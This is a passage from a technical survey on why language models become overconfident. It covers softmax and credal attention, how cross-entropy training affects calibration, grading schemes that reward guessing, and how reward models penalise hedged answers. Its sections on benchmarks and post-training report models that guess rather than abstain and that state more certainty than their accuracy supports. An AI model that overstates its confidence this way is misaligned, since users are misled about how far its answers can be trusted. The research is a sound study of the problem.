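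|---|---|---|---|
| Four of −5 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.993 |
| Four of +5 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.007 |
| −5, −5, −5, −1 | 0.948 | 0.312 | 0.912 |
| 1, 1, 1, 5 | 0.948 | 0.931 | 0.025 |
| One of +5 and 999 of −5 | 0.957 | 0.129 | 0.866 |

When the scores are uneven, the mixture does respond to their level, flattening the weights when all the matches are poor. The last row shows a side effect of the constant, which adds 1 for every position and so can outweigh a single strong match in a long text. With 1,000 positions, that match would need a score of about 10.6 to reduce the uncertainty to 0.025.

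The formula comes from evidential deep learning, which applies it to the output of a classifier. As *probly* describes, the classifier trains with a special loss and a penalty that limits the evidence. According to *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (2025), the original method is highly uncertain away from its training data by design, as a result of the chosen prior and penalty. Ji and colleagues move the formula into attention without describing any such penalty, and attention has no correct weights to train on. Their method therefore gives no particular reason to expect low scores on unfamiliar input.

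### The evidence for credal attention

Ji and colleagues trained a credal classifier on synthetic sequences from one noisy pattern and measured the average uncertainty in its last attention layer on three kinds of sequence. The uncertainty was 0.0415 on sequences from the training pattern, 0.1378 on random sequences, and 0.1953 on "nonsense" sequences, which were drawn at random from another distribution.

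Ji and colleagues predicted this order, but their experiment does not test whether softmax causes overconfidence because it has no softmax model for comparison. Standard attention appears only in a table of computing requirements, where the credal version takes 4.4 percent longer to run and 11.6 percent longer per training step. The uncertainty scores also describe the model's attention rather than its answers. Readers can't work out the classifier's calibration because the paper does not report its confidence or accuracy on the three kinds of data. Ji and colleagues state that the model makes far fewer confident errors on unanswerable questions, but they give no figures.

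By the mixture formula, an average uncertainty of 0.1953 on nonsense input means the weights were still about 80 percent softmax and 20 percent uniform, compared with about 96 percent softmax on familiar data. If answers did become less confident, the added uniform weight alone could explain it. One control would mix a fixed share of uniform weights into ordinary attention. If that worked equally well, the benefit would come from smoothing rather than from tracking evidence. Another control would compute U from the scores of an ordinary softmax transformer, without changing its architecture. If U also rose on unfamiliar input there, the warning signal would not depend on credal attention.

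### An attention weight is not a belief

The phrase "artificial certainty" treats attention weights as the model's beliefs. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) works out conditions under which a weight equals a probability. Suppose that exactly one available position is the source of the query, and that the query is the source's key plus Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$. If $\pi_j$ is the prior probability of position j, Bayes' rule gives

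$$P(j\mid q)\propto\pi_j\exp\left(-\frac{\|q-k_j\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

When the priors are equal and all keys have the same length, this reduces to the softmax of $q\cdot k_j/\sigma^2$, which is the standard attention weight if $\sigma^2=\sqrt{d_k}$. The match also holds for keys of different lengths if the prior favours longer keys by exactly the right amount. Such a prior always exists, so the match doesn't show that a trained head forms beliefs.

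Even on this reading, the weights sum to one because the model assumes that one of the positions is the source, with no option for "none of these". Any Bayesian posterior over a fixed list of options behaves the same way, because it compares the options and divides out the overall probability of the data. The mistake, if there is one, is leaving an option off the list.

Read as a probability, an attention weight would also be the probability that a position is the source, not that the answer is right. If four sentences all name Paris as the capital of France, a head may give each a weight of 0.25 even though the evidence for Paris is very strong. Another head may put all its weight on a single sentence that reports only a rumour.

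Measurements on trained models suggest that attention weights are loosely related to reliability. *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (2025) finds that in a small subset of heads, average attention weights are higher when the model answers correctly, so these weights can help detect errors. Averaging over all heads largely hides this difference. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) cites earlier work in which weights in deeper layers were often nearly uniform and only weakly related to other measures of a token's importance.

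### Other routes for the strength of evidence

A head's attention weights sum to one, but the head can still contribute almost nothing if the value vectors at the attended positions are close to zero. Nakanishi accounts for this by scaling all value vectors to the same length in the proposed replacement.

Shift invariance also applies only when every score moves by the same amount. Suppose a fifth position always has a score of 0 and a value vector near zero. The other four positions together get 2.6 percent of the weight when their scores are −5 and 99.8 percent when their scores are +5. The size of the head's output then reflects the strength of the match, even with ordinary softmax. Attention sinks may serve this purpose, and *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) traces them to normalization.

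Information can also bypass a head through the residual stream, other heads and later layers. In principle, a transformer could use any of these to represent weak evidence.

Yu and Ha tested how much of this information survives. Their Mass-Aware Attention changes the denominator so that a head's output grows when more positions share the weight. In a question-answering system that draws on retrieved passages, they trained a simple classifier to tell from the model's internal vector whether all the supporting passages were present. The classifier's AUC, the chance that it ranks a complete case above an incomplete one, was 0.585 with softmax attention and 0.790 with Mass-Aware Attention. Guessing gives 0.5. Softmax attention had left this information hard to read from the vector, and other routes through the model had not made up for it.

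However, the model's own output did not benefit, and its AUC for the same distinction went from 0.614 to 0.609. The information was available, but the part of the network that produced the score didn't use it. In a model of events in space and time, a normalization step after attention erased the added signal. The change did reduce log loss by about 2.6 percent in models that predict sequences of events. Restoring information about the amount of evidence can therefore improve predictions, but it doesn't always.

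### Weights that need not sum to one

Removing the sum-to-one constraint does not by itself restore information about how strong the evidence is. *Attention Needs to Focus* (2026) proposes Elastic-Softmax, which adds an offset to each softmax weight and replaces negative results with zero. At its initial setting, the offset for four positions is −0.25, so four equal weights all become zero. This lets a head output zero when no token stands out. But the softmax weights are the same whether all four scores are −5 or +5, so a head with four excellent matches also outputs zero. Mass-Aware Attention restores information about how many positions share the weight, but adding a constant to every score still has no effect.

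Nakanishi's screening mechanism does judge each match separately. It scales queries and keys to length one, so that their similarity s lies between −1 and 1, and computes

$$\text{relevance}=\left[\max\left(1-\frac{1-s}{r},\,0\right)\right]^2$$

where r is a learned number between 0 and 1. If r is 0.5, a similarity of 1 gives a relevance of 1, a similarity of 0.75 gives 0.25, and anything at or below 0.5 gives zero. All the relevances can be zero at once. In a comparison of 12 attention mechanisms in otherwise matched models, only screening kept both good next-token prediction and reliable retrieval on texts much longer than those used in training. Two other mechanisms in the comparison, sigmoid and squared-ReLU attention, also weight each key independently, so dropping normalization was not enough for that result. Nakanishi did not measure calibration.

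### Studies that measured confidence

Some indirect evidence is against the argument. *In-context classification* (2026) reports that a trained softmax-attention block produced logits that were less spread out than those of the model that generated the labels, and less spread out than theory predicts for linear attention, which does not normalize its weights. Less spread-out logits mean lower confidence, whereas the argument predicts higher confidence. The paper leaves the effect on calibration to future work.

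*Random Feature Gaussian Process Attention* (Mahfoozi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most favourable evidence. It treats the keys as points where a function has been observed and the query as a point where the function must be estimated. The estimate has a variance that is larger when the query is far from all the keys, so the variance reflects the absolute quality of the match. The model draws random samples with this variance and passes them to its later stages.

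They trained small image and text classifiers with the same backbone and compared their ECE. The new attention had a lower ECE than softmax on five of six datasets. On pictures of clothing it fell from 0.051 to 0.021, and on sentences from film reviews from 0.135 to 0.105. On the sixth, a set of partisan news articles, it rose slightly, from 0.120 to 0.123. The new attention also had a lower ECE on unfamiliar input, with 0.160 on heavily corrupted images against 0.209 for softmax. But the method also changes how the model compares queries and keys, adds random sampling, and raises accuracy on most of the datasets, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from removing normalization.

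A smaller change to attention reduced calibration error only slightly. In *UAT-LITE*, Hossain, Roy Dipta and colleagues (2026) ran fine-tuned BERT classifiers ten times with random parts switched off, measured how much each token's vector varied, and shrank the attention scores of unstable tokens. Average ECE on three tasks fell from 0.107 to 0.096, but it was lower with the random passes alone (0.089) and with a single temperature on the output logits (0.037). The default version shrinks all of a query's scores by the same factor, which amounts to a higher attention temperature for unstable tokens, and the weights still sum to one.

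Yadav, Adebiyi and Zhang (2026), in *Calibrating Scientific Foundation Models with Inference-Time Stochastic Attention*, improved calibration without giving up normalization. They treat the softmax weights as probabilities, draw ν positions at random, and average the value vectors at those positions. Repeating this gives a range of predictions. If o is the ordinary attention output, the covariance of the random output is

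$$\frac{1}{\nu}\sum_j a_j\,(v_j-o)(v_j-o)^{\top}$$

The spread is large when the weight falls on positions with different value vectors, and small when it falls on one position or on positions with similar value vectors. They choose ν to match the model's errors on held-out data. On weather forecasts, time series and regression tasks, their method was better calibrated than the alternatives they tested before any further adjustment. These tasks have numerical answers, so the result may not carry over to next-token probabilities. The random weights still sum to one, and four scores of −5 give the same spread as four scores of +5. The improvement therefore came from how much the value vectors at the attended positions differ, which is information that softmax attention already preserves.

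## The argument from data and the training objective

Training can prevent overconfidence even if softmax attention counts the same evidence twice or hides how weak it is, because the next-token objective penalizes wrong probabilities however the layers compute them. On this view, a model's confidence depends on its training text and objective, so overconfidence should appear where the text is sparse, where new input differs from it, or where the objective changes.

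### Why training removes uniform inflation

Next-token training minimizes cross-entropy, which is the average log loss on the tokens that actually came next. If a model's logits are all too large by the same factor, shrinking them will reduce this loss. To test for that, multiply every logit by a number b. Let $z_k$ be the logit of token k and y the token that came next. The loss of the rescaled model is

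$$L(b)=\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sum_k e^{b z_k}-b\,z_y\right]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the training distribution. Differentiating at b = 1 gives

$$\left.\frac{dL}{db}\right|_{b=1}=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_k p_k z_k-z_y\right]$$

where $p_k$ is the probability the model gives token k. This is the model's expected logit minus the logit of the observed token, averaged over the data. If it is positive, high-logit tokens come next less often than the model's probabilities imply, and smaller logits would lower the loss. If it is negative, the logits are too small. The second derivative is an average variance of the logits, so the loss is convex in b, and when the derivative is zero no other value of b does better.

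If a model always gives one of two tokens a logit of 2.197 and the other a logit of 0, it assigns the first token a probability of 90 percent. The model is overconfident if that token comes next only 70 percent of the time. Its expected logit is 0.9 × 2.197 = 1.977, and the average logit of the observed tokens is 0.7 × 2.197 = 1.538. The difference, 0.439, is the derivative of the loss with respect to b, a factor that multiplies both logits, at b = 1. The loss is lowest at b = 0.386, which lowers the probability to 70 percent and the loss from 0.765 to 0.611.

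A transformer can make this correction exactly, because multiplying the matrix that produces the logits by b multiplies every logit by b. A model at a minimum of the loss therefore doesn't have uniformly inflated logits on its training distribution. The derivation doesn't depend on how the logits are computed, so it holds whether or not attention uses softmax. Fitting a temperature after training makes the same adjustment, so it would not lower such a model's loss on the training distribution.

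The derivative also equals the model's average log loss minus the average entropy of its predictions, because subtracting the log-sum-exp from each logit gives a log probability and leaves the difference unchanged. At the minimum the derivative is zero, so the average entropy equals the average log loss. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019) uses a similar one-parameter adjustment. It proves that choosing the parameter to minimize cross-entropy brings the entropy of the model's generated text close to the true entropy rate of the language and improves the model's predictions.

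### Averages and confidence levels

Overconfidence on some predictions can offset underconfidence on others. Suppose a model faces two equally common kinds of two-way choice. On the first kind, it gives its favoured token a probability of 90 percent and is right 80 percent of the time. On the second, it gives 70 percent and is right 96 percent of the time. The derivative is almost zero, although the ECE is 0.18. The derivative weights each gap by the size of the logit, so the 10-point excess on the first kind balances the 26-point shortfall on the second.

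A network can make finer corrections than multiplying all its logits by one number. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, consider all adjustments that change a prediction smoothly as a function of its current value. They prove that a predictor is close to calibrated if and only if no such adjustment would reduce its loss much. They consider it plausible that well-trained deep networks meet this condition, but the theorem doesn't show that training achieves this. A calibrated predictor can still be overconfident on one topic and underconfident on another.

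### Finite data

Training on a finite sample can lead to inflated logits. If the token that came next had the highest logit in every training example, its logit would exceed the expected logit for every positive scaling factor b. Increasing b would then keep lowering the training loss and push the model's confidence toward 100 percent. The model would make mistakes on new text with that same confidence.

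Nakkiran and colleagues use this to explain why some image classifiers are badly overconfident while the base language models they tested are not. Language model developers watch the loss on held-out text and stop training before it rises, whereas image classifier developers care mainly about the error rate and often keep training while the held-out loss gets worse.

*In-context classification*, a Harvard study from October 2026, analyses the effect of finite data in a small model. Each prompt contains labelled examples of a yes-or-no task and one query without a label. A hidden direction w, different for every prompt, determines the labels. A point x has label 1 with probability $\sigma(\beta\,w\cdot x)$, where σ is the logistic function, which turns a logit into a probability, and β sets how predictable the labels are. The model uses linear attention, so the only softmax is at the output,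 and it trains on log loss. When prompts are long, points have many coordinates, and there are many training prompts, its logit R for a new query behaves like

$$R=c\,G_{\text{true}}+\sqrt{V_{\text{context}}+V_{\text{tasks}}}\;G_{\text{noise}}$$

Here $G_{\text{true}}$ is the correct logit, $c$ is a scaling factor and $G_{\text{noise}}$ is standard Gaussian noise. $V_{\text{context}}$ comes from the small number of examples in the prompt, which makes the hidden direction hard to estimate. $V_{\text{tasks}}$ comes from the small number of training prompts, so the learned weights favour some directions even though the task treats all directions alike.

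The model's calibration depends on the scaling and the noise together. Suppose the correct logit and the noise both have variance 1, and c is 1. When R is 2, the model gives label 1 a probability of 88 percent, but the correct probability is about 71 percent, because a high R is partly due to noise. Halving all the logits lowers the model's probability to 73 percent. A noisy model therefore needs smaller logits than an accurate one to be well calibrated.

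$V_{\text{tasks}}$ falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of training prompts, so adding prompts reduces error. Adding prompts did not reliably improve calibration, and in some configurations the model moved between underconfidence and overconfidence.

Part of the reason is how the researchers tested calibration. The new prompts contained practically unlimited examples, while the training prompts had a limited number, such as four per coordinate. A model that learned to discount noisy prompts keeps doing so when the noise is gone. With four examples per coordinate and β = 1, the formulas imply that the model's logits would be about 22 percent of their correct size, even with unlimited training prompts. A true probability of 88 percent would come out as 61 percent.

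Training on too few prompts has the opposite effect. Below a threshold number of prompts, some setting of the weights classifies every training query correctly, and the logits grow without limit unless large weights are penalized. The threshold is about 2d² when points have d coordinates and the labels are random, and it rises with more predictable labels or longer prompts. The study's miscalibration therefore arises under conditions that the rescaling derivation excludes, a small training sample and test prompts unlike the training prompts.

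### The softmax-attention comparison

The logits of the study's softmax-attention block were less spread out than the correct ones in all four settings, which combined two prompt lengths with two numbers of training prompts. Longer prompts widened the spread and brought the logits closer to the correct distribution, while more training prompts narrowed the spread. The block's cross-entropy was lower than the linear theory's with the smaller number of training prompts and higher with the larger.

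The narrow spread doesn't indicate inflation, but it doesn't prove underconfidence, because a calibrated model's logits can also be less spread out than the true ones. Suppose the true probability of label 1 is either 88 or 12 percent, equally often, and the examples in a prompt indicate the correct probability three times out of four. When the examples indicate 88 percent, the label is 1 only 69 percent of the time. A calibrated model therefore has logits of about ±0.8, although the true logits are about ±2.

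The same case shows that a narrow spread can hide overconfidence. A model with logits of ±1.5 would assign its predictions a probability of 82 percent, which is 13 points too high, even though its logits vary less than the true ones. Testing for overconfidence requires comparing the model's probabilities with how often the labels occur, which the study does only for linear attention. The study also trained the softmax block with early stopping and weight decay, which penalizes large weights. Both can keep logits small with any kind of attention.

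### Confidence in whole answers

The rescaling derivation concerns the next token in existing text. When a model writes an answer, it continues from its own earlier tokens, which may differ from anything in the training text. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) measured how the entropy, or uncertainty, of next-token predictions changes as models generate longer text. Entropy stays stable in human text but rises in model-generated text, and on two of the datasets it rose at similar rates in large and small models. Predictions therefore drift towards being too spread out, which can't explain overconfidence.

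Nakkiran and colleagues extend the loss argument to whole answers. Suppose that on one set of questions a model assigns 70 percent probability to its most likely answer, but that answer is right only 60 percent of the time. Lowering the probability of every wording of that answer would reduce the loss. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated about its answers exactly when no adjustment of this kind, chosen separately for each confidence level, would reduce its loss.

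A language model can make such an adjustment only one token at a time. To multiply the probability of every reply that means "Paris" by a factor r, and then renormalize, it would have to change its next-token probabilities to

$$\tilde p(z_i)\propto p(z_i)\,\bigl[1+(r-1)\,g(z_i)\bigr]$$

where $g(z_i)$ is the chance that the reply will mean "Paris" if token $z_i$ comes next. Going from 70 to 60 percent requires an r of 0.643. As first tokens, "Paris" gets a factor of 0.643 and "Rome" a factor of 1. "It's" gets 0.75 if it leads to Paris 70 percent of the time. The adjustment is therefore easy to learn only if the network can estimate, before writing anything, how its own replies will be distributed over the possible meanings. It does not have to know which answer is correct.

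The equivalence between calibration and loss is a theorem. The rest of the explanation is partly conjecture, including the assumption that pretraining makes all the easy improvements. If the explanation is right, base models will be calibrated when they answer directly, but they may not be when they reason step by step, since a model often cannot predict its final answer before working through the problem. Training on an objective other than cross-entropy may also break calibration.

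Nakkiran and colleagues tested these predictions in more than 650 evaluations of models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on two sets of factual questions and two of mathematics problems. For each question they sampled 50 replies at temperature 1, and took the share of replies with the most common meaning as the model's confidence. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Calibration did not improve with model size or accuracy.

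Base models that reasoned step by step on mathematics were underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right on the grade-school problems, but many samples ended in other answers. If 60 percent of the samples for each problem give the right answer, accuracy is 100 percent and confidence is 60 percent.

The researchers tested the mechanism by training small add-on modules to predict the distribution of a model's answers from the question alone. On grade-school mathematics, the models whose answer distributions the modules predicted most accurately were also the best calibrated.

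Post-trained models were often miscalibrated, typically towards overconfidence. In one comparison of three versions of Mistral-7B, the base model and a version fine-tuned on example replies with cross-entropy were fairly well calibrated. A third version, which also had direct preference optimization (training on pairs of preferred and rejected replies), was much worse calibrated. All three had the same architecture, so architecture cannot explain the difference.

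These results are strong evidence that ordinary pretraining does not make softmax transformers overconfident on questions of this kind. Softmax attention may still have an inflating effect that training removes. Each prompt also contained five worked examples, and the wording around a question can change measured confidence considerably. Nakkiran and colleagues expect worse calibration on TruthfulQA, a test built around common human misconceptions, because its questions are not representative of the training text.

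### Why calibrated models still make errors

Kalai, Nachum, Vempala and Zhang ask why a language model would produce falsehoods even if its training text contained none. Their preprint, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, appeared in September 2025, and *Nature* published a revised version under a new title on April 22, 2026. Their analysis does not rely on transformers, though they note in the preprint that a particular architecture can cause additional errors.

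They relate generating text to a test in which a classifier must judge whether a text is valid. Half of the items are valid texts, drawn as in the training data, and half are errors chosen uniformly at random. Any language model can serve as the classifier. It accepts a text if it gives that text a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. If |V| is the number of valid texts, then

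$$\text{err}\ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta$$

Here $\text{err}$ is the probability that the model generates an error, and $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the share of "is it valid" items it gets wrong. The calibration term δ is the difference between the probability that the model gives to the texts it accepts and the probability that the training distribution gives to those same texts.

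The factor of 2 arises because both kinds of test failure, accepting an error and rejecting a valid text, have half the weight in the test. An error that the model accepts has a probability above 1/|E| when the model generates text, but it makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test. A valid text that the model rejects appears in the test with half its training probability. If δ is zero, the model must place as much total probability on rejected texts as the training distribution does. At most |V|/|E| of that probability can be on valid texts, so the rest must be on errors.

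If a person's birthday never appears in the training text, a model with no other information gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364. It therefore rejects every date, including the right one, and gets half of the test wrong. With δ at zero, the bound is 1 − 1/364, or 99.7 percent, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, also 99.7 percent. The model is still perfectly calibrated, because it gives each date a probability of 1/365 and each date is correct that often.

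Kalai and colleagues argue that δ should be small after pretraining, using a derivation much like the one for b. They multiply the probability of every accepted text by a factor s and renormalize. The derivative of the loss with respect to s has magnitude δ at s = 1, so a model with a large δ could reduce its loss by a simple rescaling. A small δ is a weak form of calibration because it involves only one threshold. A model that gave every text the same probability would meet this condition even if it had learned nothing about language.

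For facts with no pattern, the bound leads back to the result of Kalai and Vempala about facts that appear only once, and extends it to questions and to training text that includes "I don't know". The proof in the supplement to Kalai and colleagues uses the Good–Turing estimate, which takes the share of a sample's items that occur exactly once as an estimate of the chance that the next item is new. Let sr be the share of training examples that give the only answer to their question, N the number of examples, and |E| the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. With at least 99 percent probability,

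$$\text{err}\ge \text{sr}-\frac{2}{|E|}-\frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt N}-\delta$$

If there are 100 million training examples about birthdays and a fifth of them are the only mention of their fact, the bound is about 18 percent minus δ. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated algorithm whose error rate is close to this bound, so the bound cannot be made much stronger.

A model can avoid these errors if it isn't calibrated in this sense. For example, a model that looks up answers in a database and otherwise replies "I don't know" makes no errors, but its output doesn't match the distribution of its training text, so its δ is large. According to the preprint, hallucination is therefore inevitable only for base models.

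These errors can look overconfident even when the model's probabilities are not. A model that spreads its probability over hundreds of dates still has to output one of them, and the sentence may read the same as one about a famous birthday. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave July 3, June 15 and January 1, but his birthday is in autumn. The changing answers suggest that no single date had a very high probability, though a reader who saw only one reply could not tell.

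A model can also be calibrated when its architecture is too weak to avoid errors. Kalai and colleagues consider a trigram model, which predicts each word from the previous two. After "She lost it and was completely out of", it can't determine whether "her mind" or "his mind" should follow, so it errs half the time if both are equally common. Training on log loss leads it to give each option 50 percent, so it is calibrated despite the errors its architecture causes.

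### Grading that rewards guessing

Models keep guessing even after developers have tuned them to be reliable. Pretraining cannot explain this, and Kalai and colleagues attribute it to evaluations that reward guessing. If a correct answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, a guess with a 5 percent chance of being right is worth 0.05 points on average, so guessing is always better than abstaining. Of the ten influential benchmarks they reviewed, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one, WildBench, gave partial credit.

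On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6 percent correctly and 76.8 percent incorrectly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0 percent correctly and 20.8 percent incorrectly, and abstained on the rest. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy alone, but if each correct answer adds a point and each error subtracts one, it scores −56.2 per 100 questions and GPT-5-mini scores −4.8.

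Kalai and colleagues propose including the penalty for a wrong answer in the question. If a wrong answer loses t/(1−t) points, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining exactly when the chance of being right exceeds t. In February 2026 they tried this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They also tested a safeguard in which a model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. The safeguard lowered every model's accuracy when no penalty was stated, with Gemini's falling from 71 to 61 percent, but it raised all four models' scores at every stated penalty they tried.

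When the stated rule deducted three or nine points for each error, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by never answering. A model that judged its chances correctly and followed the rule would not average below zero. The models were therefore too willing to answer, which could reflect inflated confidence or a failure to apply the rule. The experiment did not examine token probabilities. It changed only the prompts and scoring, so it doesn't show that training under different grading would make models better calibrated.

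Grading a model on accuracy does not by itself raise its token probabilities, since the model can answer every question while giving each answer a calibrated probability of 30 percent. Using accuracy as the training reward affects those probabilities more directly. Suppose three answers have chances of 40, 35 and 25 percent of being right. Log loss is lowest when the model gives them exactly those probabilities, but the expected accuracy of a sampled answer is highest when the model gives the first answer 100 percent, even though that answer has a 60 percent chance of being wrong. Reinforcement learning on such a reward can therefore produce overconfidence even if every answer is graded correctly, and a reward model biased towards confident-sounding replies could add to it.

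## The argument from post-training: human preferences reward sounding sure

Post-training changes a model's weights but not its architecture, so if a transformer is well calibrated before post-training and overconfident afterwards, post-training caused the change. Researchers have reported this pattern since 2022. Many of them attribute it to the reward, because human raters, and the reward models trained on their choices, tend to favour answers that express no doubt.

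### One model before and after tuning

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested Anthropic base models with up to 52 billion parameters. When multiple-choice questions came with lettered options, the largest models' token probabilities matched their accuracy well, even on TruthfulQA. But replacing one option with "none of the above" hurt both accuracy and calibration.

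Kadavath and colleagues then briefly checked versions of their models tuned with RLHF to be helpful and harmless. Calibration looked very poor, but dividing the logits by a temperature of 2.5 largely repaired it on three evaluations. At that temperature, a probability of 99 percent on one of two options falls to 86 percent. They published curves for this check but no error figures, and warned that heavier reinforcement learning might damage calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature cannot fix.

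The best-known comparison comes from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Post-training worsened GPT-4's calibration but improved its results on measures of factuality.

Later studies compare supervised fine-tuning, which keeps the cross-entropy loss of pretraining, with reinforcement learning and direct preference optimization (DPO), which raise the probability of replies that score well or win comparisons. Nakkiran and colleagues compared versions of Mistral-7B and found that calibration became much worse only in the version with DPO. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) similarly reports that supervised fine-tuning cut Qwen3-4B's calibration error from 0.163 to 0.034, while DPO and GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, made the model's confidence less reliable.

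Supervised fine-tuning may do some harm. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) tested whether models could produce random outcomes that follow a target distribution. It measured error by total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities in two distributions. A model that answers "heads" 90 percent of the time when it should do so half the time has an error of 0.4. Instruction-tuned models had higher errors than their base models in all three families, by 0.15 for Llama, 0.26 for Mistral and 0.34 for Qwen. Mistral's public description mentions supervised fine-tuning but no RLHF. Further training on text without instructions did not raise the error. The error was 0.203 for a Qwen base model, 0.168 after trillions more tokens of such text, and 0.540 after instruction tuning.

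This result shows that instruction tuning can concentrate probability on a few replies without a reward model. One possible reason is that the example replies usually demonstrate one good answer to each prompt, so training with cross-entropy pushes the model toward giving one answer. The result doesn't measure calibration on facts, because always answering "heads" doesn't involve overestimating the chance of being right about anything.

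### From a preference to a probability

RLHF begins with people comparing two replies to the same prompt. Developers then fit a reward model R, which gives each reply a score, so that differences in score predict the raters' choices:

$$P(y_1\text{ preferred to }y_2)=\sigma\bigl(R(x,y_1)-R(x,y_2)\bigr)$$

Here x is the prompt and σ is the logistic function. Finally, reinforcement learning tunes the language model to produce replies with high scores, usually with a penalty of strength β for moving away from the starting model. The distribution that best balances score and penalty is

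$$\pi_{\text{tuned}}(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{start}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\left(\frac{R(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

DPO aims at the same distribution without training a separate reward model.

The exponential can turn raters' mild preference for a style into the model's near-exclusive use of it. Suppose raters prefer a plain reply to a hedged one 60 percent of the time. The reward model fits this with a score difference of log 1.5, or 0.405. If β is 0.1, the tuned model multiplies the odds of the plain reply by $e^{4.05}$, or about 58. A model that initially used the two styles equally often would then use the plain one 98 percent of the time.

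Answers can become overconfident in the same way even if raters don't prefer confident language. Suppose a calibrated base model assigns 60 percent probability to answer A and 40 percent to answer B, and raters always pick the correct one. A reward model with no more information than the base model will learn that A wins 60 percent of these comparisons. With β at 0.1, tuning raises A's probability to 98.9 percent, although A is still right only 60 percent of the time. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) describes a similar explanation, "preference collapse", in which optimizing for preferences leads a model to neglect alternative answers that may be correct.

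In this example, tuning raises each of the base model's probabilities to the power 1 + 1/β and then rescales them, so a temperature of 1 + 1/β would undo it exactly. If β is two-thirds, that temperature is 2.5, the value Kadavath and colleagues used. This does not prove that their repair worked for this reason, but it shows how a single temperature could be enough. If the reward also favoured certain topics or styles, tuning would sharpen some answers more than others, and no single temperature could undo it.

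### What reward models prefer

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested reward models in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*. They took pairs of better and worse replies from RewardBench, a standard test set, and added a random confidence score to each reply, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3). When two replies differed only in this score, the reward models consistently preferred the one with the higher score, whether the reply itself was good or bad. The models also chose the worse reply much more often when it had the high score and the better reply had the low one. Preference data rarely contain explicit confidence scores, so the models probably generalized from other features of the replies.

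Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, studied words instead of numbers. They gave a reward model from the OpenAssistant project questions about capital cities, each with the opening words of a reply. Plain openings averaged 4.03, those with a strengthener such as "I'm certain" averaged 0.82, and hedged ones such as "I think it's" averaged −1.86. By the formula above, the gap between plain and hedged openings predicts that raters would choose the plain one 99.7 percent of the time.

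The human raters had much weaker preferences than the reward model trained on their comparisons. They mildly disliked hedges, which appeared in 5.02 percent of the texts they rejected and 4.47 percent of those they chose. They had no particular liking for expressions of certainty, since strengtheners were also slightly more common in rejected texts, at 2.95 percent against 2.72 percent. The reward model penalized hedging far more heavily than the raters did, at least in replies that broke off before the answer.

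An unhedged reply sounds sure even without explicit expressions of certainty. When Zhou and colleagues asked people whether they would rely on an answer or look it up, nearly 90 percent relied on plain statements, about the same share as for statements that expressed certainty.

Some of the penalty on hedging may be deserved. Zhou and colleagues questioned nine chat models and found that 53 percent of answers with strengtheners were correct, compared with 32 percent of those with hedges. A rater who marks down hedged replies will therefore often be marking down errors. Isolating the bias against hedging requires holding the answer fixed and varying only the hedge.

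In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested how five reward models score hedged answers, using the model Zhou and colleagues had tested and four newer ones. A good reward model should score a direct correct answer highest, then a hedged correct answer, then a hedged wrong answer, and a direct wrong answer lowest. All five scored direct wrong answers higher than the same answers with "I'm not entirely sure" in front, so the bias has persisted in newer models. When the hedge was on the correct answer, their accuracy at picking it fell by 22.6 percent on average.

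They also found that part of it is easy to remove. They averaged the reward model's internal vectors for hedged replies and for direct ones, took the difference as a direction p of length one, and subtracted that component from each new vector h:

$$h'=h-\alpha\,(p^{\top}h)\,p$$

With α at 1, this reduced the penalty on hedging in every model and left average accuracy on a general benchmark at 70.1 percent. A similar correction for explicit labels of low, medium or high confidence had mixed results. The correlation between the label a model preferred and whether it picked the right answer rose from 0.18 to 0.39 in one model but fell from 0.35 to 0.13 in another. Fein and colleagues did not train language models on the corrected rewards, so their study does not show how much overconfidence this bias causes.

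### Stated confidence after tuning

Reward models can affect stated confidence more directly than they affect token probabilities, because the text they score includes the words and numbers that express confidence. Zhou and colleagues compared base, supervised and RLHF versions of GPT-3, and base and RLHF versions of LLaMA-2. The RLHF versions used more strengtheners than hedges, while the others did the opposite.

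Leng and colleagues found a similar shift in numerical confidence scores on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test. Models with only supervised fine-tuning gave a wide range of scores, but after reinforcement learning or DPO the scores clustered near the top of the scale.

Their calibration figures don't consistently support their claim that ordinary reinforcement learning with PPO worsened calibration relative to supervised fine-tuning. For Llama3-8B, ECE was lower after PPO in 9 of 12 comparisons. On grade-school mathematics with step-by-step reasoning, it fell from 0.437 to 0.257.

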